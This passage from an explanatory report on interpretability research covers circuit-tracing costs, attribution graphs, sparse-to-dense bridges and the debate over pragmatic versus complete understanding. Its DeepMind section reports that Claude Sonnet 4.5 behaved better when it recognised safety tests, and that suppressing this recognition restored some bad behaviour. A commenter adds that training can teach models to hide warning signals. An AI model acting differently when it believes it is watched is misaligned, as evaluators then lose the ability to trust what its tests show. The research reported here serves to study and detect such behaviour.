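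Each behaviour takes longer to explain, but there may be fewer of them. Gao and colleagues needed about one researcher-day per circuit in their sparse networks. At that rate, 10,000 behaviours would take 10,000 working days, which is 40 years for one person or two years for a team of 20.

This estimate is probably far too optimistic for a large model. Gao and colleagues chose easy tasks, and the circuits in their dense networks were about 16 times larger. If the time grew in proportion, the same 10,000 behaviours would take one person 640 years. Parts shared between circuits might save time, but researchers might also have to repeat much of the work for each new model.

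The figure of 10,000 is also an assumption, since nobody has a list of a large model's behaviours. Even with such a list, explaining each behaviour separately would not show how they affect one another. 10,000 behaviours form about 50 million pairs. Most pairs may not interact, but a reviewer would need a way to find those that do.

### What automated labelling changes

A language model can write labels much faster than a person. At the rate EleutherAI estimated for GPT-2, labelling and scoring 30 million features would cost about 26,000 dollars. The cost for a larger model could be several times higher and still be small compared with the salaries for 250 years of work.

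The labels may still be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automated labels but generally found human ones more reliable. The chance of an error also grows with the number of labels. If each label independently has a 90% chance of being right, there is only about a 35% chance that every label in a circuit with ten labels is right.

Reviewers also have to decide which features belong together. On one prompt, three features responded to the word "Digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter, D, mattered. On another prompt, the same three features might play different roles. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate this grouping, but no method covered all the cases they needed, so they grouped the features by hand.

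Other researchers have automated more of the process. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) describes an open software library for finding, labelling and testing circuits made of features. Its developers have tried the library on models with up to 14 billion parameters. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* presents a method for interpreting such circuits automatically. Its evidence comes from short factual prompts on one Google model, Gemma-2-2B, and the method doesn't yet explain what determines which tokens the model attends to.

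*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) proposes describing activations directly in ordinary language. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to such an explanation, and that the program writing it may invent a thought process. These explanations therefore need the same tests as short labels, even when they are fluent.

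### Tracing a large model's interactions

To follow interactions between features, Ameisen and colleagues first replace the model's layers of neurons with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that neuron layer and all later ones. If a₁ is the list of feature activations in the first layer, a₂ the list in the second, and so on, the imitation of layer n's output is

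yₙ = D₁a₁ + D₂a₂ + … + Dₙaₙ

where each D is a matrix of learned weights leading to layer n. An ordinary transcoder would use only the features of layer n. Letting a feature write to several layers shortens the chains that a reviewer has to follow. In one example, an ordinary set of transcoders gave a chain of seven features for Copenhagen, each activating the next, while the cross-layer transcoder placed all its Copenhagen features in the first layer.

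The replacement leaves the attention layers unchanged. For the 18-layer model, it predicted the same next token as the original in 50% of cases. The test used only prompts where the original model's prediction was correct but its confidence was below 80%, so easy predictions didn't raise the score.

Since the replacement is often wrong, the researchers correct it separately for each prompt. They add back the difference between each neuron layer's real output and the imitation, and hold the attention patterns at their original values. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. They can then draw an attribution graph, which shows how active features, input tokens and error terms contribute to later features and the output. The strength of a connection between two features is

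activation of the earlier feature × weight between them

Suppose a feature that promotes the word "DAG" has a total input of 2. A feature for "DA" has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.6, so it contributes 1.2. A feature for a final G contributes 0.5. The remaining 0.3, or 15% of the input, comes from an error term that a reviewer can't explain.

This example is loosely based on the researchers' prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completed with "DAG". The graph had a path from each of the last three words, through features for its first letter, to the answer. When the researchers reversed the activations for "Digital" or "Analytics", the features that promote "DA" became weaker, as expected from the graph.

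Haiku's graph for 36 + 59 had separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum, which together gave 95. When the researchers reversed the features for the 6 in 36, the model output 98, which matches keeping the tens digit and taking the last digit of 9 + 9. But when they reversed the features for the 9 in 59, it output 91, although the last digit of 6 + 6 would give 92. The graph correctly separated the two paths but did not predict every answer.

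### What the graphs leave out

Researchers who applied attribution graphs to Haiku gained satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published came from these successes.

One problem is the part of the activations that the features do not reproduce. Ameisen and colleagues report the following averages for their largest dictionaries:

| Model | Features in the dictionary | Active per token | Reconstruction error |
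|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |

Haiku had almost twice the error even with three times as many features. This fits the idea that larger models are harder to describe, although two models with different dictionaries are weak evidence of a trend. In a graph, the missing part appears as error terms, which influence later features but have no explanation. When the researchers gave the model a disguised request for malware, almost everything active on the disguised words was error. They could see features for refusing the request but couldn't trace what had activated those features.

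Holding attention fixed also means that the graphs don't show how attention finds the earlier words the model uses. Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally", and its graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the answer. But the graph leaves out the interesting step, in which attention finds that word by looking for what followed "Aunt" before. Similarly, the graph for a multiple-choice question showed that the model copied the letter B but not how it identified B as the correct choice.

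Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. Pruning usually removes about 90% of the features and other nodes while losing about 20% of the explanation, but a pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. A reviewer has to choose between a short explanation and a nearly complete one. In one graph for an acronym, 236 nodes accounted for 87% of the input to the important nodes, by the researchers' measure, while 27 nodes accounted for 58%.

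Even a complete graph might describe the wrong mechanism, because it is based on a transcoder. The researchers tested this by changing features and comparing the effects in the original and replacement models. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. In their case studies, the researchers usually changed whole groups of features and chose the layers where this had the largest effect. Such tests can confirm the broad outline of an explanation but not each connection in it.

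A graph also covers only one prompt. To find rules that hold for all prompts, a reviewer would have to study the weights between features directly. With 30 million features, there are about 450 trillion pairs. Many of the large weights are interference weights between features that are never active together.

Ameisen and colleagues reduced this interference by multiplying each weight by a measure of how often the two features are active together. This made many connections easier to understand, but it can hide connections through which one feature suppresses another. For example, Haiku's features for familiar people suppress the features that make it say it can't answer. If the suppression always works, the two kinds of feature are never active together, and the corrected weight is zero.

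### Carrying circuits from a sparse model to a dense one

Interactions are easier to follow in a network with few connections, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping their sparse networks readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Their circuits for more complex tasks still spread some concepts over several components that also had other functions. They suggest that much wider networks might help, or that a small amount of superposition may be useful to a model.

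Even if the components stayed readable, the circuits for complex behaviours would be extremely large, because the method describes them in terms of individual neurons and channels. Commenting on Gao and colleagues' announcement, Kokotajlo pointed out that a model's high-level goals presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Sparse networks are also so expensive that the researchers don't expect anyone to train the most capable models this way. They hope instead to build a readable model about as capable as GPT-3 and look for patterns in it that also occur in larger models.

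They also tried to use a sparse network to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse network together with a series of bridges, one before each attention layer and each neuron layer. In each bridge, an encoder translates the dense network's activations into the sparse network's, and a decoder translates them back. Training rewards accurate translations. It also uses mixed networks, which start in one network and cross a bridge into the other, and rewards the sparse network when their predictions match the original dense network's.

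A reviewer can then find a readable component in the sparse network, change it and translate the change:

new dense activations = old dense activations + Bδ

Here δ is the change to the sparse activations and B is the decoder's matrix. Gao and colleagues tested this on two tasks, using networks with four layers:

- **Quotation marks.** The text contained a string that began with a double quotation mark. The researchers changed a sparse channel that records the type of mark, giving it the value it has for a single one. After they translated the change, the dense network became much more likely to close the string with a single mark.
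- **Colons.** In Python, "while True" needs a colon after it, but "return True" does not. The researchers gave the network code ending in "return True" and moved a sparse channel toward its value for "while True". The dense network became more likely to add a colon, though the effect was weaker.

These results show that a readable component in one network can help people control another. They are weaker evidence that both networks use the same circuit, because the dense network might store the type of quotation mark in a similar place but use it differently. The evidence is also weaker because training rewarded the sparse network for fitting together with the dense one. A stronger test would use the sparse circuit to predict a surprising mistake by the dense network.

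Gao and colleagues suggest that bridges might be feasible for large models if researchers limited them to one important subject, such as deception or refusal. The sparse network would have much less to learn, but researchers could not use it to check what the large model does on other subjects.

### Complete understanding or practical tools

In late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped aiming for a complete account of how networks work. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, thought in July 2025 that identifying 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should be good enough if other safety methods filled the gaps, according to Wiblin's summary of an interview with him.

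*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that progress toward complete understanding had been disappointing. Superposition remained a problem, sparse autoencoders still left large errors, and when researchers removed one part of a model, other parts often compensated. Its team now chooses practical problems with measurable results, such as discovering a goal that other researchers have secretly trained into a model.

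Its main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In safety tests, the model's rate of bad behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, but the model had also become better at recognising tests. By comparing a single pair of prompts, the researchers found a direction in the model's activations associated with this recognition. When they subtracted it, the rate of bad behaviour rose to about 8%. They had only a partial understanding of the model, and sparse autoencoders worked no better than this simple method.

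The DeepMind team reached a similar conclusion from its own work. It had expected classifiers built from a few readable features to handle unfamiliar data better than ordinary ones, but they mostly did not. The team still considers sparse autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, but it recommends collecting examples when researchers already know what they want to find. Nanda made the same case in a 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

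Leo Gao, writing for himself rather than for OpenAI, replied in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares practical methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which can give a confusing picture. He compares full understanding to using a debugger, which can reveal mistakes that nobody suspected. He also argues that people who know why a safety method works can better tell when it will stop working on new kinds of model.

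Gao sees signs of progress. His group explained behaviours with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels, whereas a well-known circuit from 2022 used more than two dozen whole attention heads for a behaviour of roughly similar complexity and left out the neuron layers. He admits the comparison is imperfect, because his group trained new networks instead of explaining existing ones. He also writes that every current method scores zero on the strictest tests of understanding researchers have devised. He thinks this gives them a clear way to measure improvement.

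One commenter on Gao's post thought full understanding was impossible because a model contains too much detail about the world for a person to hold in mind. The commenter argued that even answering particular questions would require ruling out anything elsewhere in the model that could change the answer, and saw little difference between accepting good approximate answers and taking the practical approach. Another commenter defended Gao's aim, arguing that training a model against a warning signal can teach it to hide the signal, while deeper understanding might let people fix the cause.

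Commenters on the DeepMind post had similar disagreements. One critic argued that important discoveries often come from curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have planned theirs around a practical benefit within ten years. Another reader replied that most progress comes from modest improvements.

The DeepMind team and Gao agree on more than the titles of their pieces suggest. The team doesn't say that work on complete understanding should stop, and Gao accepts that research needs measurable results. They disagree about what to measure. The DeepMind team would judge even the most ambitious work by whether it helps with practical tasks, and Gao by increasingly strict tests of whether an explanation is correct.

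The Sonnet example supports the DeepMind team's view that partial knowledge can be useful, but a change in behaviour can be hard to interpret. The team warns that researchers have to check whether a model behaves differently because it no longer recognises a test or because the intervention had side effects. This check may require more understanding than the intervention did.

### What carries over from small networks

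Some facts about small networks hold at any size because they follow from the mathematics. For example, a single neuron or transcoder feature that receives a separate contribution from each of two numbers can't detect exactly the pairs that add up to 5. Suppose its total is

f(x) + g(y) + c

and it is active when the total is above zero. The totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same combined value as those for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because both combinations contain f(1), f(2), g(3), g(4) and 2c. If the neuron is active for both sums that equal 5, it must therefore also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The network needs an intermediate step, and Ameisen and colleagues found such steps in Haiku as features for particular pairs of digits, such as 6 and 9.

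Other findings carry over only in part. The small transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied learned only to add on a circle. As Ameisen and colleagues note, Kantamneni and Tegmark found signs of a similar method in large language models, which represent numbers partly by their remainders when divided by 2, 5, 10 and 100. Haiku's last-digit path also uses remainders after division by 10. But these remainders are only half of the explanation, because Haiku also estimates the sum's size, which a network that adds only on a circle doesn't need to do.

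Small networks are also good for testing methods, because researchers can know the correct answer or check every input. If a method produces false explanations there, people have little reason to trust it on a model where they can't check its explanations. Success is less informative, since a method that works on 20 simple Python tasks may fail on behaviour that depends on thousands of features.

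Results from small networks can't show that everything a large model does has a short explanation. Closing a string requires remembering which of two quotation marks opened it, so a short explanation is easy to imagine, but judging whether a request is harmful may depend on many facts about people and the world. Gao and colleagues accept that more capable models may perform some complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.
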